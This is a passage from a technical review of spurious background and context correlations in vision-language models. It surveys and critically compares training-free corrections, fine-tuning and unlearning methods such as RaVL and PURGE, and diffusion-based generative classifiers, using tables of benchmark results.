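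Accuracy before correction differs between papers almost as much as accuracy after it. ViT-L/14's uncorrected worst-group accuracy ranges from 27.6% to 52.5%, and Peng and colleagues' uncorrected model did better than Ye and colleagues' model with SAGE. Prompt wording explains part of this variation. In Ye and colleagues' tests, a random template gave ViT-L/14 39.6% on average, 12 points more than their default template. Encoders with the same name can also have different training data, and An and colleagues seem to have used a different split of the dataset.

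Results for the same method vary between studies, so only comparisons within one study are reasonably safe. TIE* with ViT-L/14 reached 61.6% in Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' test but 39.1% in Ye and colleagues'. For RoboShot with ResNet-50, Hasanebrahimi and colleagues report 69.6% and Ye and colleagues 27.6%, although the 69.6% doesn't agree with the average and the gap listed beside it.

Most of these methods also require someone to identify the background as the problem in advance. PerceptionCLIP, calibrated projection and both versions of TIE receive a list of backgrounds, the density-aware correction receives examples of each, and a person chose which heads to remove. None of them would protect a user against a cue that nobody had suspected, such as traces of the hospital in an X-ray. SAGE doesn't need the cue to be identified, but it gained less than most of the others. SegDebias and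 counterfactual calibration don't need this either, but they can only correct for cues in a part of the picture separate from the object.

The methods also have settings to choose. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues set the strength of their correction to 10 on Waterbirds and 1 on CelebA. Choosing such values for a new task requires labelled pictures, including some from the rare groups where the model fails.

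Results on a harder task suggest that the gains on Waterbirds are a poor guide to what a user can expect. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues also tested ViT-L/14 on FMoW, a satellite image dataset with 62 classes and five nuisance values. Their method, which again used labelled reference pictures, raised worst-group accuracy from 18.1% to 27.8%. Calibrated projection raised it by about 1 point and TIE by about 2, while PerceptionCLIP lowered it to 12.6% and RoboShot to 10.9%.

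## Can further training remove the dependence?

Further training can change the associations a model has already learned, while methods that leave the model unchanged have to work around them. It also takes far fewer resources than curating a new dataset and training a new model on it. Researchers have tried changing the training images or the loss and, most recently, training models to unlearn particular links between objects and their surroundings.

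Ordinary further training can also raise worst-group accuracy, sometimes by a lot. A fair test of a new method therefore compares it with both the original model and ordinary training on the same pictures.

### Erasing objects from the training pictures

If dogs often appear with frisbees in captioned photographs, a model may match a picture of dogs alone to a caption that mentions a frisbee. Kim, Koepke and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Cross-Modal Retrieval*, found this error in CLIP and trained it further on pictures from which they had erased objects. They made each new image-caption pair as follows:

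1. They took a COCO photograph with at least two kinds of object and chose one kind to remove.
2. They checked that its removal would leave the other objects mostly intact. If it covered more than 80% of another object, they removed both.
3. An inpainting model, which fills a gap to match its surroundings, painted over the object.
4. They deleted the phrase for the object from the caption, so "Two dogs fighting over a frisbee" became "Two dogs fighting over".

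This produced 45,467 pairs, which they added to the ordinary training data. To test the model, they erased objects from new pictures and had it find a caption for each one. A caption counted as correct if it mentioned objects still in the picture and none of the erased ones.

| Further training of CLIP | Correct captions for edited pictures | Correct captions for ordinary pictures |
|---|---|---|
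| None | 58.6% | 50.6% |
| Ordinary pictures | 59.8% | 65.5% |
| Ordinary and edited pictures | 70.1% | 65.6% |

Training on the edited pictures added 10 points on the edited test without lowering the score on the ordinary one. On Flickr30k, a smaller collection that yielded only 4,650 new pairs, the gain was 1.2 points.

When Kim and colleagues filled the gaps in the training pictures with a plain average colour instead of inpainting them, the score was still 69.1%. This is evidence against the possibility that CLIP learned to react to traces of inpainting, which was used to make both the training and the test pictures. The way the captions were made mattered more. Using a captioning program instead of deleting phrases reduced the score to 61.9%, perhaps because the program had also learned from COCO and mentioned objects that were no longer there. But deleting phrases makes every new caption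 shorter, so CLIP may partly have learned to favour captions that mention fewer objects.

The method is designed for objects that appear together. It would not work in the same way for a whole background, because inpainting fills a gap using the image around it, and a whole background has nothing around it to use.

### Naming the nuisance factor in the loss

In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) changed the fine-tuning loss but not the pictures. To find misleading cues, they ran an object detector on the pictures and compared CLIP's accuracy on those with and without each detected object. One CLIP model was 62 percentage points less accurate on baby pacifiers when no baby was in the picture. A person then has to decide whether the cue is spurious, because a detector can't distinguish something that happens to appear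 with the class from a property that helps define it.

They trained only the final layers, which map images and texts into the shared space. To CLIP's usual loss they added several terms of the same form:

ℓ = −log [ exp(a · b⁺/τ) / ( Σ exp(a · b⁺/τ) + Σ exp(a · b⁻/τ) ) ]

Here a is an embedding, the b⁺ are embeddings it should be close to, the b⁻ are embeddings it should be far from, and τ is the temperature. Two of the terms, one for images and one for texts, bring members of the same class together and separate the classes. A further term separates groups, such as waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water, so that the embedding represents the background separately from the class. This term requires a background label for every training image if it uses images, but only the names of the backgrounds if it uses texts.

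The table shows the results on Waterbirds.

| Further training | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, worst group | ViT-L/14, average | ViT-L/14, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.8% | 44.9% | 88.5% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary classifier loss | 93.5% | 54.4% | 96.8% | 58.1% |
| Ordinary contrastive loss | 81.3% | 77.1% | 97.2% | 89.7% |
| Added terms, backgrounds named in text | 84.7% | 77.5% | 97.1% | 89.7% |
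| Added terms, backgrounds labelled in images | 83.2% | 77.5% | 96.9% | 90.5% |

Yang and colleagues emphasise gains of 23 and 32 points over the ordinary classifier loss, but almost all of that gain comes from the ordinary contrastive loss. The added terms contributed less than 1 point on the worst group.

The success of ordinary contrastive training is surprising, because in Wang and colleagues' experiment with coloured backgrounds it made CLIP almost useless once the colours changed. It may have helped that Yang and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and stopped training when worst-group accuracy peaked on a separate set of pictures.

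The added terms had a clearer effect on heatmaps of the image regions behind each answer. Yang and colleagues scored how well the heatmap for the correct class fit the bird compared with the heatmap for the other class, with 0.5 meaning that both fit equally well. For landbirds on water, ordinary contrastive training lowered ResNet-50's score from 0.48 to 0.13. The version with text terms scored 0.50, and the version with image labels scored 0.59. These results suggest that the terms prevented some of the harm from further training, but heatmaps show only approximately what a model uses.

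The method failed on can openers, which CLIP recognised better when a can was present. Adding the text terms lowered worst-group accuracy from 75% to 68%. Yang and colleagues point out that cans and can openers have similar metal parts, which makes it hard to suppress one without the other.

### Finding the misleading regions automatically

Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024), in *RAVL*, try to find the cue without a person's help. Their method is for CLIP-type models that someone has already trained further on a small, specialised dataset. If butterflies in that dataset usually sit on flowers, the model may take flowers as a sign of a butterfly. The search uses a separate set of pictures with class labels:

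1. It divides each picture into regions, and the model computes an embedding for each region.
2. A clustering algorithm groups similar regions, so one cluster might contain flowers and another wings.
3. For each cluster, the method takes misclassified pictures from classes that the model recognises less well when the cluster is present. It then finds the region of each picture that best matches the wrong answer. If that region belongs to the cluster in fewer than 25% of cases for every class, the method discards the cluster.
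4. It ranks the remaining clusters by G = Σ_y w_y |p_in − p_out|, where p_in and p_out are the accuracies for class y with and without the cluster. The weight w_y is small when nearly all pictures of the class fall on one side.

The method then trains the model again, treating regions from the top cluster as misleading. One new loss term makes the other regions of a picture match their own class name better than other class names. A second compares regions for a given class name:

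L = −log [ m / (m + o + r) ]

Here m is exp(s/τ) for the best match s between the class name and a region that isn't misleading, o sums the same quantity over pictures of other classes, and r sums exp(s/τ) over the misleading regions. Suppose the flowers match "butterfly" at 0.32 and the insect matches it at 0.30, with 1/τ = 100 and o negligible. The loss is then log(1 + e²), or about 2.1. If training swaps the two similarities, the loss falls to about 0.13.

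Varma and colleagues planted associations in training sets so that they would know in advance what each method should find, and kept the 654 cases in which a model had clearly learned one. On average, 61.8% of the ten regions that RaVL ranked highest contained the planted cue, compared with 21.2% for a random ranking. For the strongest associations, RaVL reached 91.1%, while the next-best method reached 42.0%. They gave every method the correct object boxes, so the search may be less accurate when software has to propose the regions.

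The gain from retraining was smaller. In the 106 settings where the search had worked best, worst-group accuracy was 31.0% with ordinary further training, 37.7% with the best rival and 40.8% with RaVL, so even with RaVL the model was wrong on most pictures in its worst group. The 8.2% improvement that Varma and colleagues report is relative to the rival's score and amounts to 3.1 percentage points. Across 192 settings with a looser standard for the search, RaVL led by only 1.3 points.

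RaVL also found cues in released models. One CLIP model was 48 points more accurate on fast-food restaurants when the picture contained a sign with text. A medical model was 15 points better at detecting an enlarged heart when metal clips from clothing appeared in the X-ray. The clips are clearly spurious, but a sign is often good evidence of what a building is. The ranking finds influential features, but a person still has to judge which ones the model should ignore.

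### Using text as an anchor

Since the style of a picture hardly affects CLIP's text embeddings, Lyou and colleagues keep the text embedding of "a photo of a [class]" fixed and train an image encoder to place pictures near it. The objective to minimise is

−I(Z; Y) + β I(Z; X | Y)

where X is the picture, Y its class, Z its embedding and I mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The first term rewards embeddings that reveal the class. The second penalises any other information about the picture that remains once the class is known. In practice, the training pulls each picture towards the text for its class and away from the others, and gathers pictures of the same class closely around that text.

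Lyou and colleagues report the best results so far on standard tests with new kinds of pictures, but their objective is less well suited to strong spurious correlations. Suppose that waterbirds and landbirds are equally common and 95% of each have the expected background. Once the class is known, the background carries only 0.29 bits of further information, compared with 1 bit if it were independent of the class. The penalty for keeping the background is therefore small, and would be zero if the correlation were perfect. Meanwhile, the first term of the objective rewards the 0.71 bits that the background reveals about the class.

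The approach should work better when the training set includes every class in several styles, such as photographs and sketches. The fixed text may also introduce its own associations, such as between camels and deserts.

### Separating the factors with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise step by step. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement*, use one to guess the nuisance factor when nobody has labelled it:

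1. An encoder turns each picture into a short list of tokens, and a diffusion model learns to rebuild the picture from them. This encourages different tokens to describe different aspects of the picture.
2. A simple classifier learns to predict the class from the tokens. The method keeps the pictures it classifies most confidently.
3. The tokens that influence the classifier most in both classes count as spurious. Their values give each training picture a guessed nuisance label.
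4. Two small sets of trainable vectors steer a frozen image encoder, one towards the class and the other towards the guessed nuisance. The method removes from each result the directions that the other one uses.
5. The final training gives more weight to whichever guessed group has the highest loss.

Zhao and colleagues train at most 0.22% of the model's parameters and report the highest worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks among methods that don't use group labels. Simple projection can delete part of the object along with the background, and removing directions from both results addresses this.

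The third step is riskier because it assumes that the features a classifier learns most easily are the spurious ones. In a dataset where the bird's shape is as easy to learn as the water, the shape could rank just as high. The method would then label the shape, a core feature, as a nuisance and train the model to ignore it.

### Unlearning links between objects and backgrounds

*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (August 2026) introduces PURGE, which trains multimodal language models to stop reporting objects that only the surroundings suggest. It sorts COCO pictures into a "retain" set, whose answers the model should keep giving, and a "forget" set, whose answers it should stop giving. There are three versions:

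- **Masking:** the retain set shows objects without their backgrounds, and the forget set shows backgrounds without the objects.
- **Model answers:** the retain set contains questions the model answers correctly, and the forget set contains its mistakes, including mistakes on pictures from which software has removed the object.
- **Cues:** GPT-4 and an object detector identify a cue for each object, such as water for boats. The retain set shows boats without water, and the forget set shows water without boats.

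Each version trains on about 8,000 pictures from each set. The image encoder stays fixed, and the training changes small added components in the language model. In two of the three models, it also changes the network that connects the encoder to the language model. The most successful loss was

L = −E_retain[ log p(y) ] + (2λ/β) · E_forget[ log(1 + (p(y)/p₀(y))^β) ]

where p is the model's current probability for answer y and p₀ its probability before training. In the cue version, y is "yes" in both sets. The pressure to lower p on the forget set eases as p falls, which makes the training more stable than simply pushing the probability down. With the settings used (β = 0.1 and λ = 1), the easing is gradual, and after a tenfold fall in p the pressure is still 89% of its initial value.

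The cue version did best in most tests, but its training data contain a reversed correlation. The correct answer is "no" for every picture with the cue and "yes" for every picture without it, so a model could learn that water means there is no boat. It would then do worse on pictures that show both a boat and water, or neither. The table gives accuracy on all four combinations before and after training.

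| Picture shows | LLaVA-1.6 | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and cue | 60% → 83% | 70% → 87% | 61% → 72% |
| Object only | 52% → 77% | 65% → 80% | 62% → 75% |
| Cue only | 32% → 59% | 46% → 63% | 47% → 58% |
| Neither | 45% → 70% | 58% → 75% | 58% → 68% |

Accuracy rose on the two combinations left out of the training, so the models did not simply learn the reversed rule.

However, the scores before training are suspiciously low. LLaVA-1.6 initially reported an object in 55% of the pictures that showed neither object nor cue, while Hosseini and colleagues measured a rate of 2.8% for a model of the same name on COCO pictures without the cue. Different pictures and prompts may explain some of the gap, but the original models may also have done badly for reasons unrelated to surroundings, such as the format of the question. In that case, some of the gain would come from practice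 with the task.

Results on POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects in pictures, raise a similar doubt. In its hardest part, the absent objects asked about are ones that often appear with those in the picture. LLaVA's accuracy there rose from 77.6% to 93.0% after training, but the whole gain came from recognising more of the objects that were present (91.7%, up from 55.2%). The published rates imply that its false positives rose from almost none of the absent objects to about 6% of them. The other two models also gained mainly by recognising more of the objects that were present.

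Causal-HalBench, which replaces one object in a photograph and asks about another, provides better evidence that the models depend less on context after training. Before training, the replacement lowered recognition of the other object by 4.5 points for LLaVA, 3.5 for Qwen3-VL and 5.1 for Qwen3.5. After training, the drops were 1.7, 0.7 and 3.2 points. Each drop is measured within a single model, so a general improvement is a less likely explanation, although a more accurate model also tends to have smaller drops.

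### What happens to general ability

PURGE introduced few new errors in the researchers' tests. After the training, LLaVA got 18 of the 1,433 MM-SpuBench questions it had previously answered correctly wrong, and it corrected 464 of its 967 errors. These counts give a final score of 78.3%, but another table in the same work gives 71.9%. The share of LLaVA's captions that mentioned an absent object fell from 41.2% to 11.3%. In a separate captioning test, its descriptions covered more of the objects present, so it did not reduce hallucination simply by mentioning fewer objects.

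The masking version did more damage. LLaVA's score on questions about relations between objects fell from 69.6 to 57.2, perhaps because training on cut-out objects doesn't teach a model how objects are arranged in a scene. The cue version raised the score to 78.4.

All these tests concern hallucination, misleading cues or the visible content of a scene, not other abilities that further training could weaken, such as reading charts or solving problems. This is a real risk, because training on SpuriVerse's synthetic pictures lowered one model's score on ordinary questions by 14 points.

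### Who identifies the nuisance factor?

Most of these methods avoid labelling the nuisance factor by hand in every picture, but they replace that work with other labels or assumptions.

| Method | How it identifies the nuisance factor | Labels it needs for training |
|---|---|---|
| Object erasure | Treats any labelled object as a possible cue | Kind and location of objects |
| Added loss terms | Object detector, then a person's judgement | Class, and background for the image version |
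| RaVL | Clusters of regions linked to errors | Class labels on a separate set |
| Text anchor | Does not identify it | Class labels on pictures from several sources |
| Diffusion model | Tokens that influence a classifier most | Class |
| PURGE, cue version | GPT-4 and an object detector | Objects present |

A method that trains without group labels may still need them for validation. Yang and colleagues used worst-group accuracy to decide when to stop training, which is possible only if someone has labelled the groups in the validation images. Without those labels, a user could easily stop at a much worse point.

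Lighting is harder to handle than objects because an object detector can't draw a box around dim light. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest using records of contrast, blur, lighting and camera angle. RaVL has a similar limitation, since changing the light alters every region. The diffusion method could in principle assign a token to lighting. Nuisance-randomized distillation can also correct for lighting if someone has recorded it for every training picture.

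### Does the repair carry over to other factors?

PURGE trained LLaVA on objects and the things that usually appear with them, but accuracy on MM-SpuBench rose for all nine kinds of cue. It rose by 11.9 points for co-occurring objects, 11.9 for backgrounds and 13.4 for lighting and shadows. The similar gains look more like a general improvement at answering questions about pictures, because targeted training should have helped most with the cues it targeted. The training may still have reduced the dependence on lighting as well.

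Other evidence suggests that further training can fix only part of the problem. When Qu and Xie trained CLIP on photographs with pasted objects, the benefit hardly extended to generated scenes. RaVL retrains the model against only the highest-ranked cluster. In UrbanCars, where the background and a second object can both mislead the model, this method would leave at least one of those cues in place, and the model might come to rely on it more.

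### Does it remove useful context?

In the earlier worked example, about nine in ten of the indistinct birds are waterbirds where the usual association holds, so a model trained to ignore the water would usually be wrong about them. Further training can therefore reduce accuracy where the surroundings are still a good guide.

On Waterbirds, whether average accuracy fell depended on the encoder. This average mostly reflects birds on their usual backgrounds. With the text terms, ResNet-50's average fell by 6 points while its worst-group accuracy rose by 33. The larger ViT-L/14 improved on both measures, perhaps because it recognised the birds well enough not to need the background.

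Varma and colleagues' tests can't reveal such a loss, because the planted cue and the class are unrelated in their test pictures. PURGE's few new errors are more informative, because they occurred mainly with small, distant, hidden or ambiguous objects, where context should help most. Researchers could measure the loss properly by testing the model before and after the training on pictures of small or half-hidden objects in their usual surroundings, and including pictures without the object in the same proportion as in actual use.

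## Do generative classifiers avoid the problem?

An ordinary classifier learns to predict the class from the picture. A generative classifier works in the other direction. It learns what pictures of each class look like, then picks the class that best accounts for a new picture. If p(x | y) is the probability of picture x under the model for class y, and p(y) is how common the class is, Bayes' rule gives

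ŷ = argmax_y [ log p(x | y) + log p(y) ]

When the classes are equally common, only the first term matters. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that this approach depends less on spurious correlations because the model has to account for the bird as well as the water.

### Classifying with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures, given a class label or a prompt. It does not compute p(x | y) directly, but Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2023), in *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Zero-Shot Classifier*, showed how to use it as a classifier:

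1. Draw a random noise pattern ε and a noise level t, and mix the noise into the picture: x_t = √ᾱ_t · x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε. The number ᾱ_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises.
2. For each class, have the network predict the noise from x_t and the class.
3. Repeat this for many noise patterns and levels, and pick the class with the lowest average squared error.

The score approximates the log-probability of the picture:

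log p(x | y) ≈ −E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, y)‖² ] + C

Here ε_θ is the network's prediction, and C is the same for every class. The right label should help the network tell what is under the noise. The error varies widely from one noise pattern to another, but the difference in error between two classes varies much less, so the method uses the same noise for all classes.

The score is only loosely a probability, because it weights all noise levels equally, while the proper lower bound on log p(x | y) gives them different weights. On ImageNet, equal weights gave 79.1% accuracy and the proper weights gave 74.0%.

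### Five benchmarks

On Waterbirds, an ordinary classifier can get 95% of the training pictures right from the background. Once it classifies them confidently, they add almost nothing to the loss, and it can memorise the rest. A generative model can always lower its loss by modelling the pictures better, so training keeps pushing it to learn about the birds. Li, Kumar and Pathak expect it to learn both the bird and the background, and to give more weight to whichever matches the class more consistently.

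They tested this on five datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, Camelyon, FMoW and CivilComments. In CelebA, gender is the misleading cue for hair colour. Camelyon has microscope images of cells, with training images from three hospitals and test images from a fourth. FMoW has satellite images, with a test set from a different period and a score for the worst region. CivilComments is a text dataset of toxic and harmless comments, where the people a comment mentions can mislead the classifier.

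The generative classifier was a diffusion model for pictures and, for text, a language model that received the class first and then predicted the comment word by word. The baselines were ordinary classifiers and three methods designed to counter spurious correlations. None of the methods used group labels for training or for deciding when to stop training.

| Dataset | Ordinary, usual conditions | Generative, usual conditions | Ordinary, hard test | Best rival, hard test | Generative, hard test |
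|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The hard test uses the new hospital for Camelyon and the worst group for the other four datasets. The generative classifier did best on all five, but its lead over the best rival ranged from half a point on CelebA to 46.5 points on Waterbirds. On Camelyon's medical images, its error rate at the new hospital was less than half the ordinary classifier's, although results on this dataset were noisy. On the satellite images, it was still wrong almost two-thirds of the time in the worst region.

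The lead on Waterbirds is partly due to weak rivals. Li, Kumar and Pathak trained every classifier from scratch, whereas the ResNet-50 that Sagawa and colleagues trained further reached 60.0% on the worst group. The diffusion model also had some outside help, because it worked on pictures compressed by an encoder that had learned from other data. With a simple encoder fitted only to Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell to 61.7%, which reduces the lead to 29 points. (On Camelyon, the simple encoder did better, with 93.8%.)

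A pretrained model and group labels can give higher scores. Dai and Joshi reached 85.7% by retraining a final layer on CLIP's image embeddings with DFR, a method that normally balances the groups. DFR was also a baseline in the generative study, but without group labels it could balance only the classes, and it scored 31.6%.

### What explains the improvement?

Li, Kumar and Pathak also plotted accuracy on the hard tests against accuracy under the usual conditions. On Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative models fell on the same line as the ordinary ones, so their higher worst-group scores were about what better recognition overall would produce. On CelebA, CivilComments and possibly Camelyon, the generative models lay above the line, which is better evidence that they resist misleading cues.

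Model size is an unlikely explanation. The diffusion model has 395 million parameters and the smallest ResNet has 26 million, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. For text, the researchers compared models of the same size and design. An ordinary classifier scored 35.7% on the worst group, and 35.4% when it was also trained to predict the comment without knowing its class. The generative classifier scored 61.4%, so learning to predict text does not by itself explain the improvement.

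However, the generative classifier's average accuracy on comments was about 12 points lower than that of the other two. If the worst group consists of toxic comments, a model that just predicted "toxic" more often could show the same pattern. Accuracy for each class and group would help rule this out.

The researchers also measured how strongly each comment was still changing the model during training. The influence of comments that fitted the usual association soon faded in the ordinary classifier but not in the generative one. This fits their argument, but they acknowledge that a generative model can always make a single example more probable. The continuing influence could therefore come from learning about any part of the comment, including parts unrelated to toxicity.

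### Why there is no causal guarantee

A generative classifier has to model everything in the pictures, including how often waterbirds appear on water. In the earlier example of an indistinct bird on water, a perfect generative classifier would therefore answer "waterbird" with 90% confidence, the same as a perfect ordinary classifier.

Any advantage must therefore come from how the models learn from limited data.

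### When the advantage appears

A toy setting in the same study makes it possible to calculate when a generative classifier does better. Each example belongs to class y = 1 or y = −1 and has these features:

x_core = y + noise with standard deviation σ
x_spu = yB with probability 0.9, and −yB otherwise

The data also include 1,024 features of pure noise. The generative classifier is linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which models each class as a bell-shaped cloud of points. The ordinary classifier is logistic regression.

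With σ = 0.15, the core feature is enough to classify the data perfectly. Both methods had similar average accuracy, but LDA needed less data to learn the right weights. It put almost no weight on the spurious feature after only 16 training examples, while logistic regression relied on that feature until it had thousands. With few examples and many noise features, logistic regression could use the noise to fit the examples that the spurious feature misclassified, so it had little need for the core feature.

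When σ was 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression, both on average and on the exceptions. Li, Kumar and Pathak explain that a generative classifier gives the most weight to the features that predict the class most consistently, and the core feature had become less consistent.

The formulas point to a further reason. With unlimited data, the correct log-odds for class 1 are

2 · x_core / σ² ± log 9

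where the sign depends on the spurious feature and log 9 is about 2.2. LDA uses 4.4 in place of 2.2, because it treats a feature with only two values as if it followed a bell curve. At σ = 0.15, the first term averages 89 for class 1, so the mistake is harmless. At σ = 0.6, it averages only 5.6. LDA would then be right on 63% of the examples with a misleading spurious feature, whereas the correct odds would give 84%. A generative classifier with a poor model of the background can therefore rely on it more than the data justify.

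In Xue and colleagues' model of contrastive training, variation in the core feature has the opposite effect and gives the animal more weight. The best kind of training may therefore depend on how much the objects in a class differ from one another.

The researchers also varied the strength of the noise and of the spurious feature, using 32 training examples. When the noise was strong, LDA did better both on average and on the exceptions, and when it was weak, logistic regression did better on both. In between, logistic regression had the higher average accuracy and LDA did better on the exceptions. The researchers place Waterbirds and FMoW in the strong-noise region, and CelebA and CivilComments in the intermediate one. But they assign the datasets by their results, without measuring the noise in the pictures or text, so a user could not tell in advance which method would suit a new dataset.

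### Generative training or denoising?

The improvement might come from learning to remove noise rather than from modelling p(x | y). Chen, Inouye and Gao (2025) tested a model that generates a picture as a sequence of tokens, from coarse to fine, and can compute the sequence's probability directly, without denoising (*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier*). The table compares classifiers trained on ImageNet, using 100 classes.

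| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Sketches | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 45.5% | 34.7% |
| Diffusion model | 90.3% | 53.7% | 29.4% |
| Token model | 89.3% | 34.0% | 24.5% |

(The ObjectNet test used 113 classes.) The diffusion model did better than ResNet-50 on sketches, but the token model did worse. Chen and colleagues infer that the robustness probably comes from denoising. This is plausible for sketches, but denoising can't explain the result on CivilComments, where the generative classifier, like the token model, predicted a sequence without denoising. Sketches also change the style of the whole picture, so these results provide little evidence about misleading backgrounds.

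Neither generative model had an advantage on ObjectNet, the photographs of household objects. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues found no advantage there for their diffusion classifier either, but they found a large gain on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. They acknowledge that a diffusion model may do well on ImageNet-A partly because it makes different mistakes from a ResNet.

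### Text-to-image models without further training

A text-to-image model can classify pictures without being trained for the task, by comparing its denoising error under prompts such as "a photo of a duck". It inherits the associations in its web training data, which for Stable Diffusion 2 was a filtered part of LAION-5B. Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues measured Stable Diffusion 2's accuracy on ImageNet at 61.4%, compared with 58.2% for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 encoder and 76.8% for a much larger OpenCLIP model. Clark and Jaini tested the same idea with another generator, Imagen, in *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models are Zero-Shot Classifiers* (2023).

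Results on Waterbirds seem to be lacking for this kind of classifier, but Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) tested one on altered backgrounds in *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*. They compared Stable Diffusion 2 with an OpenCLIP model that has the same text encoder, using several versions of 525 ImageNet pictures from 20 classes.

| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|
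| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Generated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Altered colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Altered texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Altering the background's colour or texture lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 15 and 19 points, respectively. According to the study's text, OpenCLIP lost about 2 points, but the reported accuracies show drops of 5.5 and 7.4. Removing the background lowered Stable Diffusion's accuracy by 10 points and OpenCLIP's by less than half a point. These altered backgrounds are not associated with a competing class, so the test measures sensitivity to the background more than spurious correlation. The generated backgrounds are closer to a test of association, and they improved Stable Diffusion's accuracy more than OpenCLIP's, though Stable Diffusion also had more room to improve.

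Fathi and colleagues attribute this to the score, which adds up the error over the whole picture, so a large background affects it more than a small object does. They found more error in the background than in the object at every noise level. This alone is weak evidence, because the classifier compares classes by how much the error changes with the prompt, and any error that is equal under every prompt cancels.

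Suppose a bird covers 200 of the 1,000 positions in a picture. The right prompt lowers the error by 0.02 at each of them, and the wrong prompt lowers it by 0.006 at each of the 800 background positions. The totals are 4 and 4.8, so the classifier picks the wrong class. In an ideal model, the water in the earlier example could never favour waterbirds by more than 19 to 1, however much of the picture it filled, because once part of the background shows water, more water is no longer evidence about the bird. The practical score has no such limit, because it adds up the reductions in error at every position.

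A test on images of several objects supports the explanation based on area. Stable Diffusion chose between two captions that differed in one object. It was right 95.3% of the time when that object was the largest in the image and 58.5% when it was smaller. OpenCLIP scored 99.7% and 76.8%.

### Choosing the noise level

The background might matter less if the classifier used only low levels of noise. Yue, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Learner Parameterization by Diffusion Time-steps*, calculate how often the best possible method would confuse two pictures x and x′ after adding noise:

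error = ½ [ 1 − erf( √ᾱ_t ‖x − x′‖ / (2√(2(1 − ᾱ_t))) ) ]

Here erf is the error function from statistics. At ᾱ_t = 0.5, two pictures that differ by 1 unit are confused 31% of the time, and two that differ by 4 units only 2% of the time. Small details, such as an aircraft's windows, therefore disappear at lower noise levels than the sky behind it. At noise levels where the sky is still visible, the network can reconstruct it without the class label, so the label can help only with the details.

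Yue and colleagues train a small addition to Stable Diffusion for each class from a few labelled pictures, and give most weight to the noise levels at which fine details disappear. Their method did better than OpenCLIP and its adapted versions, by up to 21.6%, on tasks such as telling aircraft models apart. They note that it can't remove a spurious cue that is itself a fine detail. Such cues probably include traces of the camera or of image compression, while a change of light across the whole scene should be easier to exclude.

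### Computing cost

The number of calculations grows with the number of classes, because the model has to score each one. For Waterbirds, Li, Kumar and Pathak used 100 noise patterns for each of two classes, so each picture required 200 passes through the network. They describe the amount of computation currently needed as impractically high.

Li, Prabhudesai and colleagues used Stable Diffusion as a classifier on an RTX 3090 graphics card. It took 18 seconds to classify a pet picture by breed and about 1,000 seconds to assign a picture to one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. In Chen and colleagues' test with 100 classes, the diffusion classifier needed about 415,000 billion operations per picture, the token model 4,600 billion and ResNet-50 about 4 billion.

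A faster model can first rule out unlikely classes. When CLIP chose the 20 best candidates, the time per ImageNet picture fell to 150 seconds and accuracy rose from 61.4% to 62.6%. But if a misleading background keeps the right class off CLIP's list, the diffusion model can't choose it.
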